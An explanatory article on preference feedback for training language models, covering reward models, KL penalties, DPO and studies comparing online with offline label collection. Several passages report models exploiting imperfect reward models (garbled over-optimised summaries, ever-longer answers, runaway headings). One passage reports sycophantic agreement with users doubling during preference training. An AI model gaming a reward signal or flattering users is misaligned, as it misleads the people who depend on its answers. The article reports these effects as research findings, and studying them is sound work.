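# Collecting human preference feedback while a language model is being trained

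## What is preference feedback and how does it train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The model gains a great deal of knowledge from this stage but is still a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a large model that continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, followed by material on plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers next train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and RLHF usually comes after that. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Each pick is a preference label, and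 training on many thousands of labels makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response people pick.

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose which looked better. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had a scoring rule. OpenAI later applied the idea to text, starting with summaries and then moving to general instructions.

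Researchers call the model in training a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The model before RLHF is the reference policy.

### One prompt from start to finish

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues, includes a short example. The prompt asks whether a remark expresses a negative or a positive sentiment, and asks for no reasons. The remark is a health tip saying that about 20% of the water we take in comes from foods such as lettuce and melon. Because the policy spreads its probability over many responses, sampling it repeatedly gives different answers. The researchers drew sixteen responses, including "positive" and "Neutral."

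An annotator then picks one of the two responses. In that study, a larger model trained on real human choices simulated the annotator. The annotator might pick "Neutral," but one who read the instruction strictly might choose the other response, since the prompt offered only two options. The label records only which response the annotator preferred, not whether that response is correct in any absolute sense.

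The reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, then raises its score for "Neutral" a little and lowers its score for "positive." Next, the policy changes. In the basic rule that Asghari and colleagues use, the push on a response is the reward model's estimate of its chance of winning, minus one half. If the reward model, after many similar labels, gives "Neutral" an 88% chance, then "Neutral" gets a push of +0.38 and "positive" a push of −0.38. At 50% each, there is no push. The next time the prompt comes up, the policy is slightly more likely to produce "Neutral." Because the same parameters generate every other response, the effect also spreads to similar prompts, which is the purpose of the training.

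### Why people compare and do not score

Annotators can score each response, for example out of seven, or choose the better of two. They do not share a scale, which makes scores less informative than they look. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of feedback on the same responses. About 80% of the scores were above 4 out of 7. Human annotators gave a large share of responses the full 7, while the AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did so less than 5% of the time. When most scores are near the top of the scale, they are little help in choosing between two decent responses. Comparisons need no scale, and Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning.

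The two kinds of feedback also disagree. Bansal and colleagues inferred a choice from each pair of marks and compared it with the annotators' direct choice. The two differed in 58% of cases for humans and 59.4% for the AI judge. These figures include cases where one method produced a tie and the other a choice, since "equal" was a permitted answer. Ties don't explain all of the disagreement, though. In some cases, annotators gave higher marks to the denser response but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two side by side.

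AI judges tend to be more consistent when they compare responses than when they score each one separately. *MENLO* (2025), a study of response quality in 47 languages, found that models marked responses much more reliably when they saw two together than when they saw one alone. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges agreed on which response was better 87.7% of the time when they compared directly and 74.6% when they scored separately. Direct comparison also came closer to the majority view of human annotators (73% against 63–69%). The advantage was not universal, though, since separate scores were already fairly reliable when the judges were rating quality. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also warns that a judge's bias towards longer responses or towards a particular position on the page can affect comparisons more than separate scores.

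### From choices to scores

A single choice says nothing about how much better the winner was. Frequencies do. If one response beats another nine times in ten, it is presumably better by more than a response that wins six times in ten. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns this thought into a formula. Each response has a score r, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A score gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where a difference in points predicts the chance of a win. Only the gap counts: scores of 3 and 1 predict exactly what scores of 102 and 100 predict, so the zero point is arbitrary. The formula is an assumption about people, and real choices depart from it in several ways, but nearly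 all of RLHF builds on it.

Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. Suppose eight annotators compare A with B and seven choose A. If the two scores are equal, the probability of that exact run of choices is 0.4%. If A's score is higher by 4, the probability is 1.6%, because the model then gives too little probability to the one choice of B. The best gap is the natural logarithm of 7, about 1.95, which gives 4.9%. If all eight had chosen A, there would be no best gap, because a larger one would always fit better. Lambert reports that overfitting of this general kind is one reason developers commonly train for only one pass through the labels.

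In practice hardly any pair gets eight labels. Most get one. Developers take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to reduce

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

averaged over all the labels. Because one network scores every response, labels on thousands of different prompts pool their information. The loss also decides how hard each label pulls. The pull is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice: 0.12 if it already had the winner ahead by 2, and 0.88 if it had the winner behind by 2. Surprising labels move the scores most.

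Preference labels are noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To collect comparisons faster, they had each annotator rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

### What the policy maximises

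The next step is to train the policy to produce text that the reward model scores highly, but taking this too far makes the text worse. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, shows a Reddit post by a 28-year-old wondering whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. A policy that had optimised too hard against the reward model began its summary with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and the rest was worse. The reward model's score for such text was meaningless because its training data had contained nothing like it.

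So developers charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of ln(policy probability / reference probability). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al.), the penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can judge and discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response.

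This objective has an exact solution. For each response,

best probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Return to the water prompt and pretend that only two responses exist. Say the reference policy gives "positive" 80% and "Neutral" 20%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, and dividing by their sum gives "Neutral" 65%.

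| β | Best probability of "Neutral" (reference: 20%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 93% |

At β = 1, the best compromise is 65%, which gives an average reward of 1.30 and a penalty of 0.47, for a total of about 0.82. Staying at 20% gives an average reward of 0.4 and no penalty, for a total of 0.40. Going all the way to 100% gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a total of 0.39. In general, the objective can be rearranged as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the solution above. The policy doesn't affect Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the solution exactly.

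In the formula, a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward, and a very rare response needs a large reward to become common. Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for real text, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. They sample responses from the policy, score them, and adjust their probabilities slightly up or down over many steps, usually with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

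### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both Z and the separate reward model. They turned the solution inside out. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward must follow from the best policy:

reward = β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) + β ln Z

Z depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels in Bradley-Terry, which uses only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. In the example at β = 1, "Neutral" went from 20% to 65% and "positive" from 80% to 35%. The gap is ln(0.65/0.20) − ln(0.35/0.80) ≈ 2, the score difference we started with. The policy's change from the reference policy therefore defines a set of scores.

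Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices probable, using the same loss as before. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. DPO needs no reward model and no sampling during training. It remains popular because it is simple, although Lambert cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning performed slightly better. Lambert also notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one more.

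### Win rate

To see whether training worked, researchers usually report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's on prompts kept out of training. A win rate of 50% means the judge prefers each equally often. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries written by people as the baseline. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning won 43%.

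A win rate is hard to interpret unless you know the baseline and the judge. Ouyang and colleagues' largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% of those with GPT-3 given a few worked examples in its prompt. Length also affects win rates, and Stiennon and colleagues' fell by about five points once they controlled for it. The result can also depend on whether judges compare responses or rate them. Bansal and colleagues built one system from comparisons and another from ratings. The comparison-based system had the larger lead over the untrained model when humans compared responses (11.2 points against 5.3), but the ratings-based system was slightly ahead when humans rated them (5 against 4).

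*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only measure based on preference data alone. However, equal increases in win rate can require different increases in score. On a single prompt under the Bradley-Terry model, going from 50% to 60% takes a score gain of 0.4, while going from 85% to 95% takes 1.2. Win rate also describes the finished model, whereas bandit theory measures regret, the value lost during learning.

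### When labels arrive, and who picks the pairs

So far, nothing determines which model should write the responses annotators compare. Asghari and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, and their runs give a sense of the scale involved.

In offline collection, the starting model writes every response and annotators label them all before training begins. In periodic collection, the researchers worked in rounds. They gathered 25,600 labels, trained a new reward model and a new policy, gathered another 25,600 labels on that policy's responses, and retrained from scratch on all the labels so far. In online collection, both models change slightly after every batch of 64 labels, and the updated policy writes the next batch of responses. Other writers use terms like these more loosely. Stiennon and colleagues call their method "offline", but they alternate between collecting large batches of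 labels and retraining, which is periodic collection in the sense used here. Lambert observes that people also call preference data "on-policy" when it comes from a recent model related to the current one.

Active selection differs from online collection, though writers often conflate them. Collecting online means that the responses come from the current model, while selecting actively means that a person or an algorithm chooses which prompts or responses to label. Either is possible without the other. Asghari and colleagues' plain online method samples sixteen responses to each prompt and sends two of them, chosen at random, for labelling. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this kind of approach passive exploration, in which the data are fresh but nothing steers them towards what is unknown. Earlier work that Asghari and colleagues describe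 selected pairs by the reward model's uncertainty while the language model stayed fixed. Christiano and colleagues (2017) did both, and found that their selection method made results worse on some tasks.

Active selection chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral." because, of all the pairs among the sixteen responses, it was the one whose outcome the reward model was least sure of. The pair at the other extreme was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on it would have taught the model almost nothing. Asghari and colleagues report that their full system matches offline RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels, but that system changes both when labels are collected and which pairs are labeled. Only the comparison with their plain online method shows how much of the reduction comes from selection.

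## Why collect preferences during training instead of beforehand?

As a language model trains, its responses become less like the ones that annotators judged. At the start, the labels cover the kind of text the model writes. After a few thousand updates, the model may write longer answers or make new kinds of mistakes that no label covers. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, which means that a model is working on data unlike the data it learned from.

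### A reward model that is right early and wrong later

Suppose people care only about an answer's length, and the true score of an answer L hundred words long is 4L − L². They prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that. The starting model writes answers of 50 or 100 words, and when people compare one of each, they choose the longer one 78% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

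A developer fits a reward model to thousands of these choices. A reward that rises linearly by 2.5 points per hundred words fits them perfectly, because the fit depends only on the difference between scores, and that difference is correct.

| Words | True score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 5 |
| 400 | 0 | 10 |

A more flexible reward model could represent the true curve, but training on the early choices would not favor it, since both rules predict those choices equally well.

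Training then pushes the policy towards longer answers. With β = 1, the best policy under this reward model raises the odds of a 400-word answer against a 100-word one by a factor of e^7.5, about 1,800, when the odds should have fallen by a factor of 20. If the starting model wrote one 400-word answer for every thousand 100-word ones, the trained model writes nearly two 400-word answers for every 100-word one. Between a 200-word and a 400-word answer, the reward model gives the longer one a 99% chance of being preferred, while people would choose the shorter one 98% of the time.

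More labels on the early pairs wouldn't fix this. The reward model already predicts those choices correctly, so the updates from new labels would cancel out on average. But a single label preferring the 200-word answer to the 400-word one would change the reward model almost as much as any one label can.

Real reward models lose accuracy in a similar way. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested preference models on responses from a policy in training and found that the models became less accurate as the policy drifted from the labelled data.

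### New responses without new labels

Papers use the word "online" for two different remedies. A developer can sample responses from the current policy and score them with the existing reward model, which takes only computing time. Or the developer can have annotators compare the new responses and update the reward model with their choices. In the length example, only new labels correct the error, because the old reward model would keep rating 400-word answers highly no matter how many it scored.

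Most of the research tests using a reward model, instead of people, to judge new responses during training. This helps a good deal, even though the reward model is trained on the same labels that DPO would use directly and contains no extra information about people's preferences.

Tang and colleagues compared offline and online training in a controlled experiment on four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human annotators, and used it to relabel the data and later to evaluate the results. In the offline arm, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, they trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to pick the winners among responses the policy had just written. Both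 arms used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between chosen and rejected responses towards a fixed target. The online arm received no new golden labels, so the experiment tests only the effect of using fresh responses.

The researchers compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from that model. The online policies generally did better at the same divergence, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, with the largest differences in summaries and helpfulness. The offline arm had the advantage of a search over learning rates and penalties, while the online arm used one setting. The comparison doesn't account for the greater amount of compute that online training uses.

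Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations, including that online training does better because it uses more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. This policy did hardly better than one from ordinary offline training, except on the chat data, where it came close to the online policy. Yet training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. It seems to matter that each pair arrives while the policy is still writing similar responses. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

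To test whether offline training did worse because its responses were poor, the researchers had the finished online policy write both responses in every pair. Offline training on this much better text barely improved the starting model. Pairs worked better when the starting model had written at least one of the two responses.

Changing the loss and enlarging the model didn't remove the gap either. When the loss used only the winner of each pair, online training still did better on two of three datasets. With that loss, however, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so variety explains more of the gap there. The gap narrowed slowly with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters but didn't close.

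### Better at ranking, worse at writing

The study's strangest result is that online policies wrote better responses than offline policies but were worse at ranking them. A policy trained with a DPO-like loss can rank responses by its implied scores. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, and online policies ranked slightly under half correctly. Preference models of the same size ranked more accurately than either kind of policy, which may give online training a better signal. Among the offline policies, however, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate.

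A policy can learn to rank two responses correctly without becoming more likely to generate good ones. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 10% each, and training cuts the chosen one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%. With β = 1, the policy now gives the correct ranking a 91% probability, so the loss is low. But the total probability of all other responses, which nobody has compared, has risen from 80% to 98.9%. Tang and colleagues observed the drop in the probability of chosen responses that Lambert describes, and it was sharpest in the offline runs. Online training keeps sampling from the current policy, so a bad response that becomes common will soon be sampled and scored.

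After these tests, the explanation still standing was on-policy sampling itself, which comes close to restating the result.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, propose a mechanism based on coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data include those that a good policy would produce. They prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage. There must be a constant C such that, for every response and every possible policy,

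policy probability / reference probability ≤ C

The reference policy has to give a reasonable probability to any response that any policy might produce, which is infeasible for real text. If each token of a 50-token response has a 10% chance, the whole response has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so C must be at least 10⁵⁰.

Online methods need only local coverage, which means the same ratio must be bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Online training can stay inside that region because it measures the KL penalty on responses the policy itself generates. For example, if the reward model's scores lie between −2 and 2 and β = 1, the best policy's divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed 4.

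An example with three responses shows the difference. The reference policy gives A and B 50% each and C nothing, and people like A and B equally. A policy that keeps the 50–50 split fits the labels, but so does one that gives A and B 5% each and C 90%, because DPO's loss depends only on how A and B have changed relative to each other. The second policy has an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, but DPO's loss doesn't reflect this because no labelled pair contains C. An online learner would sample C and incur the penalty. The formal proof gives a stronger result than this example, showing that even if DPO's implied scores for A and B are almost exactly right, the small remaining error can leave some probability on C.

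For both kinds of method, the upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to C times the square root of the reward error. The local C is never larger than the global one, but it can still be large. For example, with a KL allowance of 1, a policy can put about 9.5% of its probability on a response that the reference policy produces once in a million tries.

This account is consistent with the shuffling experiment. Shuffled online data contain a wide range of responses, but offline training still includes no check on which responses the model is becoming more likely to produce.

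Based on this theory, Song and colleagues propose a modification of DPO called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, the algorithm computes the usual DPO loss on labelled pairs, then samples responses from the current policy to estimate and reduce its KL divergence from the reference policy. The sampled responses don't need to be labelled or scored. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gain on a chat benchmark was about two points. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries, so keeping the policy close to the reference explains only part of the advantage of online methods.

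### Judging may be easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues doubt that coverage is the main explanation, although three of them co-wrote the coverage paper. They compared offline and online DPO using the same settings and the same human labels. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on those labels, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Online DPO won by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. Both versions kept the model near the reference policy in the same way, so that can't explain the difference. Like Tang and colleagues, they tested fresh responses scored by a reward model that received no new human labels.

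Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a limited set of labels can be enough to train a decent reward model even when it is too small to train a decent policy directly. Reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are best according to some simple reward model, while DPO searches among all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

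The idea also predicts when online training should stop helping. When the task was to write two-word summaries, where judging and writing should be about equally hard, the gain from online training shrank to about one point. It vanished when the researchers scored summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, since a judge who knows the reference text could write it out. The two-word result is weaker evidence because there are far fewer two-word responses than full summaries, which also improves coverage. The word-overlap result is harder to explain by coverage.

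### How fresh do the responses need to be?

The responses used for training do not need to come from the very latest version of the model, according to Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how often the current policy replaced the model that generated the responses. An off-the-shelf reward model did all the scoring and never changed, so the experiment tested the effect of fresh responses. The length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO, 81.6% when the generating model was replaced every ten updates, and 83.1% when it was replaced at every update.

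The reward model favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during online training. The researchers chose their final models with a length correction, but some of the 30-point gain may still come from exploiting the reward model. Their mathematics experiment avoids that problem because a program checked the answers, though the advantage over offline training was smaller. Accuracy on one test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.9% with a refresh every 100 updates, about the same as with continual refreshing. Less frequent refreshing is more practical with human annotators, who can't keep pace with every update.

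### When fixed data do as well or better

Some models learn more from other models' responses than from their own. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a ready-made set of responses with fresh samples from the model in training. The same AI judge labelled both sets, which keeps the standard constant but again involves no new human labels. These are the length-controlled win rates after one round of DPO:

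| Model | Before | Ready-made responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr's result reversed in the second round. After a first round on ready-made responses, it reached 33.3% with a second round on its own responses, compared with 23.8% with a second round on more ready-made ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses and later needs good ones of the kind it writes itself. This seems right but incomplete, since a weak model can't learn much about good answers by comparing two of its own poor ones. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the related point that online preference methods remain limited by what the model generates, which is why some researchers push models to explore.

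*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) poses a more radical challenge to collecting preferences during training, because it used no on-policy responses and no annotator. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote every "chosen" response, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote every "rejected" one, and DPO on these pairs improved an 8-billion-parameter model. The trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose recipe used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, across eleven benchmarks. But Tülu 3's preference data were also fixed before training, so the experiment shows that a fixed dataset can be very cheap, not whether online training would have beaten both.

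One of their smaller experiments also shows the danger. They trained a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then produced 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned from the pairs that more headings were better, with no limit, much like the reward model that learned "longer is better."

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a leading open model, describes preference training on a mixture of these strong-over-weak pairs and pairs judged by GPT, followed by reinforcement learning. The two kinds of pairs produced complementary gains. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during preference training and stayed high through reinforcement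 learning. The strong-over-weak pairs raised it more than the judged pairs did.

A fixed dataset can give poor results for reasons other than stale responses. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that became less accurate after DPO on a ready-made set built for Olmo 3. The same recipe didn't harm a model with a more conventional architecture, and the developers solved the problem by switching off two mechanisms that balance work between parts of the network. Updating only the rejected responses may achieve little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO with fixed chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones is roughly supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones.

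### What new labels would add

None of these experiments collected new human labels. The case for collecting them rests on theory and on the fact that reward models become less accurate as the policy changes. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that gets true preference labels on its own responses in every round. Training on the first batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more responses like those the best policy would write, and its labels are more informative.

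In this model, an offline learner needs about C/ε² labels to reduce its error to ε, where C again measures coverage. An online learner needs about C × ln(1/ε), plus a term that doesn't depend on coverage. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the offline learner needs a million labels and the online learner needs 23,000 plus the extra term. Both need roughly C labels before they learn anything useful, so a poor starting model means collecting many labels either way. The proof assumes that choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly and that policies have a simple mathematical form, so the ratio can't be assumed to hold for real models.

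The experiments in the same paper use a fixed reward model instead of annotators, and the gains over offline DPO are modest. Three rounds of online DPO raised a Llama 3 model's win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, while offline DPO reached 41.3%. After one round, online DPO trailed offline DPO at 39.8%.

The theory also bears on how to spend a labelling budget, since Kim and colleagues suggest that labels are most useful early, when coverage is poor, and again late, when the policy needs fine corrections. Developers have already collected human labels repeatedly during training. Anthropic, for example, updated its models roughly weekly with new comparisons.

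## Who gives the feedback, and how is collection organised?

Developers can get new labels during training from hired annotators, a language model judge, or the product's users. Hired annotators usually deliver labels in batches, often weekly. A model judge can return labels in seconds and users can provide feedback within an hour, but these faster labels don't always reflect what people want more accurately.

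### Hired annotators

Anthropic's weekly updates ran for about five weeks at the end of a longer project. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there.

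The researchers first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons on a model that had not yet been through RLHF. They collected another 52,000 on responses that an early reward model had selected, usually as the best of sixteen. Each week after that, they trained new reward models on all the labels so far, trained new policies against those reward models, and had workers compare the new policies' responses. This phase added 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. Anthropic called the method "iterated online" RLHF, though it is a form of periodic collection.

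RLHF tends to make a model's responses more alike, so workers have less to choose between. Anthropic partly addressed this by keeping several versions of the model in use at once.

Workers clearly preferred the final models to models trained only on the earlier data. The final models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test. Using identical settings, they trained one policy on the 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from all three phases. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful, but only a third of the mixture came from the weekly updates, and the test can't separate their effect from that of the best-of-sixteen data. Bai and colleagues also warn that the quality of their workforce probably improved during the project.

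As the responses improved, workers' choices became harder to predict. The final reward model matched their choices 74% of the time on data from the first phase, 70% on data from the second and 67% on data from the weekly updates.

The workforce was small, and at one point about twenty people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic vetted workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, expecting good writers to be good judges too. It did not filter them by which responses they chose. When the researchers later labelled some of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Workers weren't expected to check facts, and they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

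Meta ran a much larger operation for its Llama 2 chat models, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons from annotators in weekly batches (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated how much better the chosen response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". To limit the distribution shift described earlier, Meta gathered labels on the latest version of the model before each new round of tuning.

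A new round of training can also undo earlier progress. Meta trained its third RLHF version only on responses sampled from the second, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds Meta also trained on the best responses from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

Meta kept the same basic arrangement for Llama 3, with six rounds of new labels. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on every label collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. Some pairs also had an edited version of the chosen response, which gave a ranking of three responses (edited, chosen, rejected) and so three comparisons instead of one.

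Less is public about what developers do now. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, found no figures for the size of Anthropic's preference data after the 2022 paper, only a remark that Claude 2's training included some non-English feedback. The developers of Olmo 3, who publish their recipe, used a GPT model as the judge. In 2025 the coding company Cursor wrote that most other providers still trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and that they released a new model every few months. Cursor competes with these providers, but its description fits the published accounts.

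### Why labels come in batches

In principle, a model could train on human labels as they arrive. The system built by Asghari and colleagues updates after every 64 labels, so at Anthropic's pace of 4,400 labels a week it would update about 70 times a week. The obstacles are mostly in the work that surrounds labelling.

Developers have to recruit annotators, write guidelines for them and check their work. Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors led to markedly different models, and they inspected samples by hand. They also held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward models. Collecting data in batches gives developers time to catch a vendor's careless work before the policy is trained on it.

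Retraining is also expensive. Meta researchers reported in 2025 that one round of reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model used 256 high-end processors for one to two days. A developer who restarts training for each round, as Anthropic did, will want many new labels each time to justify the expense. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, calls repeated rounds of human labelling effective but expensive and slow.

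Fully online training can also use more labels than a small workforce can supply. One Google DeepMind experiment used an AI judge to compare 128 pairs of responses at each of 12,000 steps, about 1.5 million comparisons in total. Anthropic's workers would have needed almost seven years to make that many.

### Online AI feedback

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gets feedback from a larger language model during training and doesn't require training a reward model. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, the larger model chooses the better one, and a DPO update makes the policy more likely to produce that response. The updated policy then writes the next pair.

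The researchers show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and average its two estimates to offset its position bias. For example, if the judge gives response A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second, the average is 55%, so A wins narrowly.

On a summarisation task, ordinary offline DPO improved quickly and then got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, when it had overfitted its fixed dataset. Online DPO kept improving. Human raters then compared the best version of each:

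| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

The two methods differed in the source and amount of feedback as well as its freshness. The offline policy learned from human labels on other models' responses, while the online policy learned from the judgements of a much larger model and could have as many as it needed. This difference may matter, because *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* traces the gains from reinforcement learning with AI feedback almost entirely to a common practice in the earlier, supervised stage, where the demonstrations are written by a weaker model than the one that later gives the feedback. The feedback may simply be making up for those weaker demonstrations.

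A stronger judge probably doesn't explain everything, though. Raters comparing four models' summaries at once preferred online DPO's 58% of the time, and the other models included one trained by reinforcement learning on AI feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the judge was no stronger than the model in training, because both started as the same model. Human annotators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time when the judge scored responses directly, and 68% when the scores came from a reward model trained on the judge's choices. The researchers suggest that the direct method did better partly because it has no reward model to become outdated.

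An AI judge's criteria are also easy to change. When Guo and colleagues instructed theirs to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and quality stayed above the starting model's. With human annotators, the same change would require new guidelines and new labels.

### An open recipe

Calling a large model for every comparison still costs money. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a cheaper recipe for researchers who can afford neither human annotators nor constant use of a large judge. A reward model makes all the choices:

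1. Train a reward model on public preference datasets.
2. Take 20,000 prompts and have the current policy write several responses to each, half of them with more randomness than the others.
3. Score the responses, and keep the best and the worst as a labelled pair.
4. Run DPO on all the pairs collected so far.
5. Repeat with the new policy and another 20,000 prompts, for three rounds in total.

Ranking responses by scoring each one takes much less work than comparing them in pairs. For eight responses, the reward model produces eight scores, whereas a judge that compared every pair would need to make 28 decisions.

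The recipe started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.2% to 31.3%. Offline DPO reached 22.5%. Scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests mostly held steady or improved. But the responses became much longer, although the reward model's scores were only slightly biased toward length. Dong and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty from the reward for each extra token.

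The recipe generates new responses during training but never updates the reward model, so its mistakes remain. Guo and colleagues' judge doesn't change during training either, but it did not learn its preferences from a narrow set of old responses.

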